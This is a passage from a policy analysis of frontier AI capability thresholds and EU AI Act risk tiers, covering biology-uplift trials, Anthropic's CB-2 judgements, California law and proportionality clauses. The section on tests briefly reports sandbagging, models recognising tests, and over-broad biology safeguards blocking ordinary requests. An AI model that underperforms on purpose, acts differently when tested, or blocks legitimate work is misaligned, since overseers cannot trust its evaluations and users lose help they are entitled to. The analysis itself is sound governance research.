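The policies cover similar risks, but a model could reach one threshold and not another. A model that helps a novice make small amounts of a known poison may reach OpenAI's High level, but Anthropic's threshold also requires the potential for catastrophe. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to use such a weapon as well as on what the model can do.

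The choice of baseline can matter as much as the word "significantly". OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, so help that a novice could also get from a rival's free chatbot still counts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta uses outcome-based thresholds, which depend on whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Under that test, a company could release a model that gives dangerous help if other models already give the same help.

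None of the three policies gives a number for "significantly", "meaningful" or "uplift". A company could turn its standard into a bright-line rule, for instance that a model must not double a novice's chance of success, but it would then have to measure that chance.

### Measuring help at the laboratory bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The novices attempted tasks of the kind needed for work with viruses. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

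The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI either lowering a novice's chance of success or more than doubling it.

A much larger trial would narrow the range. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12%, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The trial would also take months, and companies had already replaced the mid-2025 models by the time Hong and colleagues' results appeared.

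The trial and Anthropic's test of Opus 4 suggest different conclusions, though they measured different things. Novices wrote much better plans with AI but did not clearly do better at laboratory work. A company that gives more weight to the plans will find that a model gives "significant help" sooner than one that waits for laboratory results, and the policy's wording does not settle which approach is right.

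### What compute, capability and risk thresholds are for

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a different use for each kind of threshold. It recommends compute thresholds only as an early filter, as Heim and Koessler did. Capability thresholds help determine whether a developer must add safeguards before a large training run or a release. A risk threshold is the amount of harm, at a given probability, that society or a company will accept.

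Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents continued safe flight at most once in a billion flight hours. In the UK, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had no such limits. The companies had based their thresholds on abilities that worried them, but it was unclear whether those thresholds kept the risk at an acceptable level.

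A simple model shows how a risk threshold could determine a capability threshold. Suppose that $n$ groups a year try to cause a catastrophe, each succeeds with probability $p$ without AI, and a success kills $H$ people. If an AI model multiplies their chance of success by $u$, the extra expected deaths per year are

$$\Delta R = n\,p\,(u - 1)\,H$$

If a regulator will accept at most $R^{*}$ extra expected deaths, the largest acceptable multiplier is

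$$u^{*} = 1 + \frac{R^{*}}{n\,p\,H}$$

With invented figures of ten groups, a 1 in 100,000 chance of success ($p$), a million deaths and a limit of 50 extra expected deaths, $u^{*}$ is 1.5. If $p$ is actually 1 in 10,000, $u^{*}$ falls to 1.05, and if it is 1 in a million, $u^{*}$ rises to 6. Nobody knows $p$ to within a factor of ten, so even an exact risk threshold gives a capability threshold that is little better than a guess. Even if 1.5 were reliable, a company could not have used it to decide what to do about the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, because 1.5 is well inside their interval.

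This is why Koessler and colleagues did not want companies to base decisions on risk estimates alone. They recommended that companies define acceptable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base decisions on directly, and that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. But they thought risk thresholds could prevent motivated reasoning, since a company that had stated its limit in advance would find it harder to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. They considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, because setting it involves weighing possible deaths against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

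The three thresholds cannot replace one another. Training compute does not directly measure what a model can do in biology, and a biology test cannot show how many people will misuse it. The risk also depends on who has access to a model and which safeguards it has. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. A capability test of the underlying model gives the same result for both, although giving every user Mythos would be much more dangerous.

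### Anthropic's close calls on novel weapons

Anthropic has a second, higher biology threshold for novel weapons. In its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), it calls the ability to help with known weapons CB-1 and with novel ones CB-2. In every 2026 decision on its strongest models, Anthropic placed them at CB-1 but below CB-2, sometimes with considerable doubt.

In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

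Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biology tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Those weaknesses limited its ability to replace rare human experts. The argument is sensible, but it makes one uncertain judgement depend on another, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

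In November Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the finding but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Comparing each model with the last works well if abilities grow gradually, but if a model suddenly overcomes the weaknesses that held its predecessors back, its developer may have no test ready that is hard enough to measure the improvement.

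Anthropic changed how it handled doubt about capability thresholds between 2025 and 2026. Its October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so when the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached one, it applied the safeguards for that threshold. Under the 2026 policy, the company explains whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, so a judgement that a model is below the threshold still counts even if it is "much less clear".

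This affected the safeguards less than one might expect. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It already gave Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 expanded biology safeguards without finding that any of them had crossed CB-2. For the whole industry, it recommends stronger protection at CB-2, which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. This would probably include security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

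### A threshold that changed in May 2026

Anthropic also changed its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. The February version of its policy had set the threshold at models able to "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new threshold is set at models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet it, a model must enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have needed one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

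Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argued that the new threshold was strictly harder to reach, so it weakened the policy. He objected that Anthropic now presumed a shortage of top experts was the only obstacle that mattered, and he criticised the system card for calling the change a clarification.

Mowshowitz is right that the new version requires more capability from the model, but "strictly" is too strong because Anthropic also lowered the level of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

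The change mattered by June, when Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which is very close to the February version's "significantly help". Under that version, the main remaining question would have been whether the resulting weapons could be far worse than COVID-19. Under the May version, Anthropic could accept that the model gave significant help and still place it below the threshold. The revision may have described the danger better, but Anthropic made it shortly before it had to apply the threshold to a stronger model.

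### When a company rewrites its own promise

The February 2026 revision substantially changed what Anthropic committed to. In the 2025 version, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The revision separated the plans Anthropic expected to carry out regardless of what its rivals did from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

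Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic did promise to delay development if it had or was about to have a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It also promised to match its competitors' safety measures if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had made a strong case for safety.

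The argument about rivals is serious, but it changes what a trigger does. A promise that depends only on a model's abilities binds the company even when keeping it is expensive. Under the new version, the company must also judge what its competitors have built and how safely, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information. Its duties could change because of a rival's secret work, as could those of a laboratory under a cap for the five fastest developers.

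OpenAI also changed its triggers in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk. It kept two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, choosing to handle it through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

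Companies publish revisions to their capability thresholds, which is better than quietly ignoring a threshold. Anthropic's board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, and the policy includes a log of past changes. Still, a company can escape a voluntary threshold by changing it, while escaping a legal one requires changing its product or its accounts.

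### Tests that come late and can be too weak

Before training, a developer can calculate a model's compute but only estimate its abilities, though the estimate may still be useful. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the High level for biology. In July, the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. Companies can therefore prepare safeguards for a trend without knowing which model will need them.

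The moment a model reaches a threshold can still surprise its developer. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, so a developer can discover that a model it is still building already requires stronger protection.

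The tests are also hard to predict. Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped fixing tests in advance because its most accurate ones changed too often. The change probably improves its judgements, but employees and outsiders can no longer check them against a test chosen before the results were known.

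A company can most easily stay below a capability threshold by testing its model weakly, even unintentionally. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting its best performance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Weak elicitation is harder to detect than underreported compute, which records of thousands of chips would contradict, because a score doesn't show how hard the testers tried.

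The model may also do worse in a test than it could. In 2025, OpenAI made sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, one of its research categories. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its misalignment analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Good tests of CB-2 abilities take a lot of human work. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, which left little time to run a trial like Hong and colleagues' on each model.

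### Who makes the judgement

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (an employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs.

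These people have the best access to the evidence, but they also work for companies that want to release the model. This can affect the result even when everyone acts in good faith, because "significantly" allows several honest answers and a company under commercial pressure can choose the one that lets it go ahead. Before publishing its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

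Outside evaluators are one answer to this problem. Anthropic's policy requires them to have experience in testing dangerous capabilities, and neither the organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost unredacted report and may publish their disagreements. Their review would help catch weak elicitation and convenient readings of "significantly" that insiders may overlook.

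But the policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A close call on biology is not enough to require one, though the trust can ask for a review in other cases. Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year, but that check does not cover whether its conclusions were right. A reviewer such as MCNAIR can examine a biology decision without an invitation, but can use only what Anthropic has published.

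The other answer is a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer. If a model passed its tests, the company was supposed to have reason to think that a model with six times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would still be below the threshold. The next full tests were due after a fourfold increase, so they should have happened before a model reached the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and it dropped the figure because the science of evaluation could not support one. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but Mowshowitz worries that they may improve in a sudden step instead.

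Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches the capability level of concern. Anthropic also left a margin with Opus 4 by applying the safeguards before it was sure that the model needed them. Both approaches reduce the harm from an imprecise test, but neither determines how wide the margin should be.

Margins can also block users' legitimate requests. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Before the change, safeguards meant for a few dangerous requests had evidently stopped a great deal of ordinary biology. This is over-inclusion again, but it applies to single questions instead of a whole model. It is easier to correct because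 a company can adjust a classifier in weeks and exempt trusted researchers from it.

### Capability in law

Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of capability thresholds to companies. SB 53 names some of the dangers, including "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon, but the developer decides which test result is too high. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that under this arrangement companies choose the rules and then have to follow them.

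The first public dispute about this arrangement concerns whether OpenAI followed its own rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning the tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control.

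One limit of this kind of law is that a company can rewrite its voluntary triggers without necessarily changing its legal duties. OpenAI's best-known triggers are in its Preparedness Framework, but it wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for regulators. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep the legal document vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. For example, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out tiers only because OpenAI had promised them.

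The EU's AI Act contains a capability test. It bases its systemic-risk class on "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because the test compares models with each other instead of measuring danger, a model that met it can fall behind as the best models improve, without becoming any safer. Most providers don't have to apply the definition because of the compute presumption, and the Commission has a list of further criteria for its own designations.

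California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would bring capability further into the law. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower compute threshold. The bill defines "dangerous capability". A statutory definition would prevent a developer from changing the term's meaning by revising its own policy, as Anthropic did with CB-2. It would also give embedded evaluators a definition to apply that the company did not write.

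A statutory definition will not make the ability it describes easier to measure. To decide whether a model gives a novice dangerous help, an evaluator will still have to rely on written plans, expert opinions and small laboratory trials. The bill would mainly change who interprets that evidence. It also keeps a compute threshold, so it could still fail to cover a small biology model with a dangerous ability.

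AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's attempts to define a similar threshold suggest that this provision would be hard to apply. In February 2026 the company set its threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant twice the progress or twice the researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified progress. If AI normally improves ninefold a year, the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in one year ($9 \times 9$).

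In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to exclude cases where progress stays constant only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Under the July version, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company can revise its own text within weeks, whereas California's legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the state's law.

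## Risk tiers by area of use in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on AI systems mostly depend on what a system is used for, which a test of a model's abilities cannot show. The same face-comparison algorithm can therefore fall under different rules. At an automated border gate, software that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip is outside the high-risk class. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the system is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act prohibits police from comparing faces with such a database live in a public place, apart from a few exceptions such as searches for missing people.

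*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples of the Act's four tiers. The Act prohibits social scoring. It allows high-risk systems such as medical diagnostics, but places duties on their providers, the companies that develop or commission these systems and put them on the market. Providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. Spam filters and the AI in video games have few duties or none.

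Gasiola and colleagues don't count the transparency duties as a separate risk level. This makes sense because a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be subject to those duties on top of the high-risk ones.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Lawmakers could therefore reuse older laws' decisions about which products are dangerous.

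The EU's legislators still had to define "safety component", and they have already replaced their first definition. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed it because it left providers unsure whether their systems qualified and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that shortens waiting times would not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone.

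Article 6(2) relies on Annex III, which lists particular high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most AI systems in these areas are not on the list, and a system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of them.

A provider can check a list easily, but some of this list's boundaries are odd. It includes pricing for health insurance but not for car insurance, and credit scoring only for natural persons, not companies. If a bank uses AI to score a woman who wants a mortgage, the system is high-risk. An unfair score could also hurt her if the bank scored her because she was backing a loan to her own company, but the European Commission puts that use outside the list because the company is the main beneficiary.

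The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so it does not take the system off the list of high-risk uses.

### The exit in Article 6(3)

A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still take it out of the high-risk tier. (Article 6(3) has no such exit for regulated products.) The system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

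- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

All four descriptions are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the decision. Gasiola and colleagues treat them as signs of low risk. The Commission's draft uses them as the only test, so a system that fits one can leave the tier even if some risk remains. A provider whose system fits none of them cannot remove it from the tier by showing that it is safe.

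The provider makes this decision without needing approval. Gasiola and colleagues write that deployers, the organisations that use a system, can make it too, but the Commission's draft mentions only providers. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why it is on the list, which description it fits and why, and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. A national market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

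### Software that sorts job applications

Suppose a company sells software that puts CVs into a standard layout. It uses a language model to find the dates, degrees and job titles, so it is an AI system. Annex III lists AI for recruitment, including systems that "analyse and filter job applications".

The draft does not make it entirely clear whether the reformatting tool is on the list. In one passage, the European Commission says that tools that only present facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may be outside it. Elsewhere, it treats tools that convert file formats or organise CVs as listed but able to use the exit. A tool that uses the exit needs a written assessment and registration, while a tool outside the list needs neither.

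If the company then adds a search box so that recruiters can search its database of CVs, the Commission would still exempt the product. But the Commission classes a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist of matching people. A search of the database for nurses with five years' experience also returns a list like this. The difference is probably whether the recruiter or the software does the selecting. If the software returns every CV with the right terms in alphabetical order, the recruiter has set the filter. If it treats a care-home job as close enough to nursing, or puts the best matches at the top, it has started to evaluate applicants. Many search engines match related terms and rank results, so an ordinary upgrade could make the product high-risk.

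The Commission describes the necessary degree of influence with the words "materially", "appreciably" and "meaningfully", and gives no figure for any of them. Companies' capability thresholds have the same weakness.

Finally, the company adds a score for each applicant and a list of the top five. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but it is a main input to their decision, and the Commission classes such tools as high-risk. None of the four descriptions fits, because scoring people is not a narrow procedure, there is no completed human assessment for the software to improve or check, and a specific evaluation of a candidate is more than preparation.

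The provider could not use the exemption in Article 6(3) even if its customers read every CV anyway and the ranking changed nothing, because the article excludes any system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as likely performance at work. Ranking applicants by suitability fits this definition. The reformatting tool also processes personal data, but it only copies a degree from one place to another and draws no conclusion about the applicant.

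The profiling rule makes the result more predictable, because the software's output usually shows whether it evaluates people. By contrast, a provider has an incentive to argue that its ranking hardly influences recruiters, and an authority would have to study how recruiters work to prove otherwise. The table applies the draft guidelines to some variations.

| What the software does | On the Annex III list? | Can it use the exit? |
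|---|---|---|
| Puts CVs into a standard layout | Probably | Yes |
| Schedules interviews | Yes | Yes, as a narrow procedural task |
| Ranks applicants by suitability | Yes | No, it evaluates and profiles them |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymous data | Yes | Yes, as pattern detection |
| Looks for inconsistent hiring and evaluates individual recruiters | Yes | No, it profiles the recruiters |
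| Ranks vacancies for a job-seeker who runs the search | No | Not needed |

The provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting the ranking tool into modules with narrow tasks, because the Commission assesses modules that work together as one system. As with the credit scorecards, the provider has a better chance of avoiding the tier if people assign the points for each qualification by hand, because the program might then not be AI under the Act.

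### A proposed method for calculating risk

None of these steps involves calculating a risk. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the legislature and the Commission set the tiers by assessing whole types of use in the abstract. Without a published method of calculation, providers make part of the judgement themselves when they classify their own systems and, within the high-risk tier, decide how to reduce the risks.

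Their August 2026 paper proposes a method, after showing how much freedom the Act leaves in measuring probability and severity and in combining them. Probability depends on which event one counts. Suppose that a CV ranking tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection among 5,000 applicants is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

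A provider could report a probability of 0.1% or 99.3%, and either would be correct. If it collected no data on rejected applicants, it could report that it had observed no errors.

Severity has no obvious unit. An EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but damage to democracy is hard to value in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with people's rights, on a coarse scale from low to very high.

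The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and add up the results:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

Gasiola and colleagues think this is not enough, because an extreme but very unlikely harm can count as a minor risk. They would consider severity first, then probability. They would then weigh the expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose, and how much regulation reduces the risk against what it costs companies and authorities. A system would go in the lowest tier that keeps the resulting risk acceptable.

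Their main example is emotion recognition at work. The Act prohibits it except for medical or safety reasons, when it is classed as high-risk. They argue that the intrusion on workers is severe either way, but that protecting someone's health or safety can justify the lower tier, where the high-risk duties reduce the remaining risk.

This explains the existing exception well, but the method could not easily have produced it, because someone has to decide how much intrusion a given gain in safety justifies, and the paper has no scale for that. If an employer wanted to detect stress among call-centre workers to protect their health, two careful regulators could apply the method and disagree about which risk tier the system belongs in.

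The choice of severity scale can also change which of two risks ranks higher. A harm at level 2 of a four-level scale might have a probability of 50%, and a harm at level 4 a probability of 20%. If the levels have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the expected risks are 1.0 and 0.8, so the milder harm is the greater risk. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below (1, 10, 100 and 1,000), the expected risks are 5 and 200, and the ranking is reversed. A company that could choose the scale could therefore choose the ranking, which is the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warned about.

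Gasiola and colleagues also think Article 6(3) lets a system leave the high-risk tier if its probability of harm is low. The Commission's draft does not support this. A ranking tool would still be high-risk even if its provider proved that it made one error per million applicants. Providers therefore have less opportunity for risk hacking at this step than they feared. Providers can gain more by changing how they describe a product, for instance by calling it a tool for "organising" applications.

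### The cost of finding the right tier

The maker of a spam filter can see within minutes that nothing in Annex III resembles its product, so the Act's broad definition of AI does it little harm. Companies working in one of the eight areas have more to do. The draft guidelines run to nearly 150 pages on Annex III, about ten of them on recruitment. The company with the reformatting tool has to consider the definition of AI, the prohibitions, the list, the four descriptions and the meaning of profiling before it can conclude that it needs a short written assessment and a database entry. A large software company can spread that work over many products, while a start-up may have only one. Terms such as "materially influence" and "safety component" also need interpreting, but by fewer companies than the definition of AI does.

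### Chatbots with no particular use

Tiers based on use work worst for systems that people can use for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as broadly useful is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the system choosing job candidates.

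Suppose a restaurant owner pastes 40 applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. If the chatbot's provider has not clearly excluded recruitment, the chatbot is a high-risk system, even if most of its users only want help with e-mails. If the provider has excluded recruitment in all its materials, the restaurant has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose. Under Article 25, the restaurant could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to document software it did not build. Both results are out of proportion to a risk that affects 40 applicants at one restaurant.

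The Act avoids this problem in its separate rules for general-purpose models, which use compute and capabilities to identify systemic risk. The Omnibus added a prohibition that also goes beyond intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Parliament and Council, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as others that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and whose providers have not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. This approach suits a general image generator better than a test of intended purpose does, but the provider must first judge which precautions are reasonable.

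The Omnibus also moved supervision of many of these systems from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

### The timetable for the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to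 European Parliament Research.

The Commission's guidelines on classification are late too. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, though authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

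Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling its CV ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, while a competitor that releases an identical tool five weeks later must meet all of them. This gives companies a reason to release early and to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the tool fairer. A provider that regularly retrains its tool on new hiring data must also judge when the changes are significant enough to end the exemption.

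## Proportionality clauses and how much effort they require

A company that knows its CV ranking tool is high-risk still has to decide how much testing, documentation and supervision is enough. The AI Act gives few figures for this and relies mostly on proportionality clauses, which require a company to match its effort to the risk, to its own size or to the complexity of its work. Providers of the largest general-purpose models face the same question under different clauses.

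### A limit on regulators and an instruction to companies

Proportionality has two meanings in EU law. It limits what public authorities may impose to what their aim justifies, which protects companies from excessive demands. It is also an instruction to scale a duty up or down, which leaves companies to work out how much they must do.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit as a three-part test. A measure must be suitable, meaning it serves a legitimate aim consistently and with at least some success. It must be necessary, so an authority may not use it if a less restrictive measure would work equally well. And it must be balanced, so its burden may not clearly outweigh its benefit.

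Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, wants to know whether a model can find flaws in software. It orders the provider to hand over a copy of the model's weights. The order is suitable, because the office can run its tests on the copy. It is not necessary if the office would get the same results by testing the model on the provider's servers. Even if the tests required a copy, the order might not be balanced, because someone who stole the copy could do more harm than the tests would prevent.

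### What each clause scales to

The European Commission's online edition of the AI Act includes the amendments of July 2026. Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in a way that takes account of their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires providers to adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against risks. Article 17 lists 13 elements of a quality management system, such as procedures for testing, data management and incident reporting. Providers must implement these elements in proportion to their size.

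Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary and spells out what Article 55 of the AI Act requires of providers of models with systemic risk. Many of its measures have their own scaling clause.

| Provision | What the clause scales | What it scales to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Recital 26 | The type and content of the rules | Intensity and scope of the risks |
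| AI Act, Article 8(1) and Recital 64 | All requirements for high-risk systems | Intended purpose and state of the art |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Measures against risks | The risks found, and what is technically feasible |
| AI Act, Article 17(2) | Quality management | Size of the provider's organisation |
| Code, recital (c) | Scrutiny, documentation and reporting | Systemic risk at each stage of the model's life |
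| Code, Measure 4.1 | Safety margin | The risk, and uncertainty about risks, tests and safeguards |
| Code, Measure 5.1 | Safety measures | How the provider releases and distributes the model |
| Code, Measure 6.2 | Security measures | Growth in the model's capabilities |
| Code, Commitment 7 | Detail in reports to the AI Office | Size and capacity, for smaller companies |
| Code, Measure 8.1 | Division of responsibilities | Governance structure and complexity of the organisation |
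| Code, Measure 9.2 | Detail in incident reports | Severity of the incident |
| Code, Appendix 3.3 | Tests of safeguards | How far the release decision depends on them |

These quantities can conflict. A start-up with 12 employees and a dangerous product should do less because it is small and more because the product is dangerous. Article 17(2) deals with this by requiring providers of any size to keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed for compliance. The start-up can presumably write a shorter test plan and give one person several roles, but it cannot leave out the tests.

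The Code takes a similar approach. A small provider may put less detail in its reports and make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, instead of the committee a larger company would use. It still has to evaluate its model, though it can ask the AI Office for help with the rules on outside evaluators.

The Code also makes it hard for providers to scale down their measures because risk is low. According to its first recital, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which covers two parts of the EU proportionality test but omits balance. Under a literal reading of that definition, a provider could not call a safeguard inappropriate just because it costs far more than it is worth. The recital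 on proportionality probably softens this, but it links effort to risk and does not mention cost.

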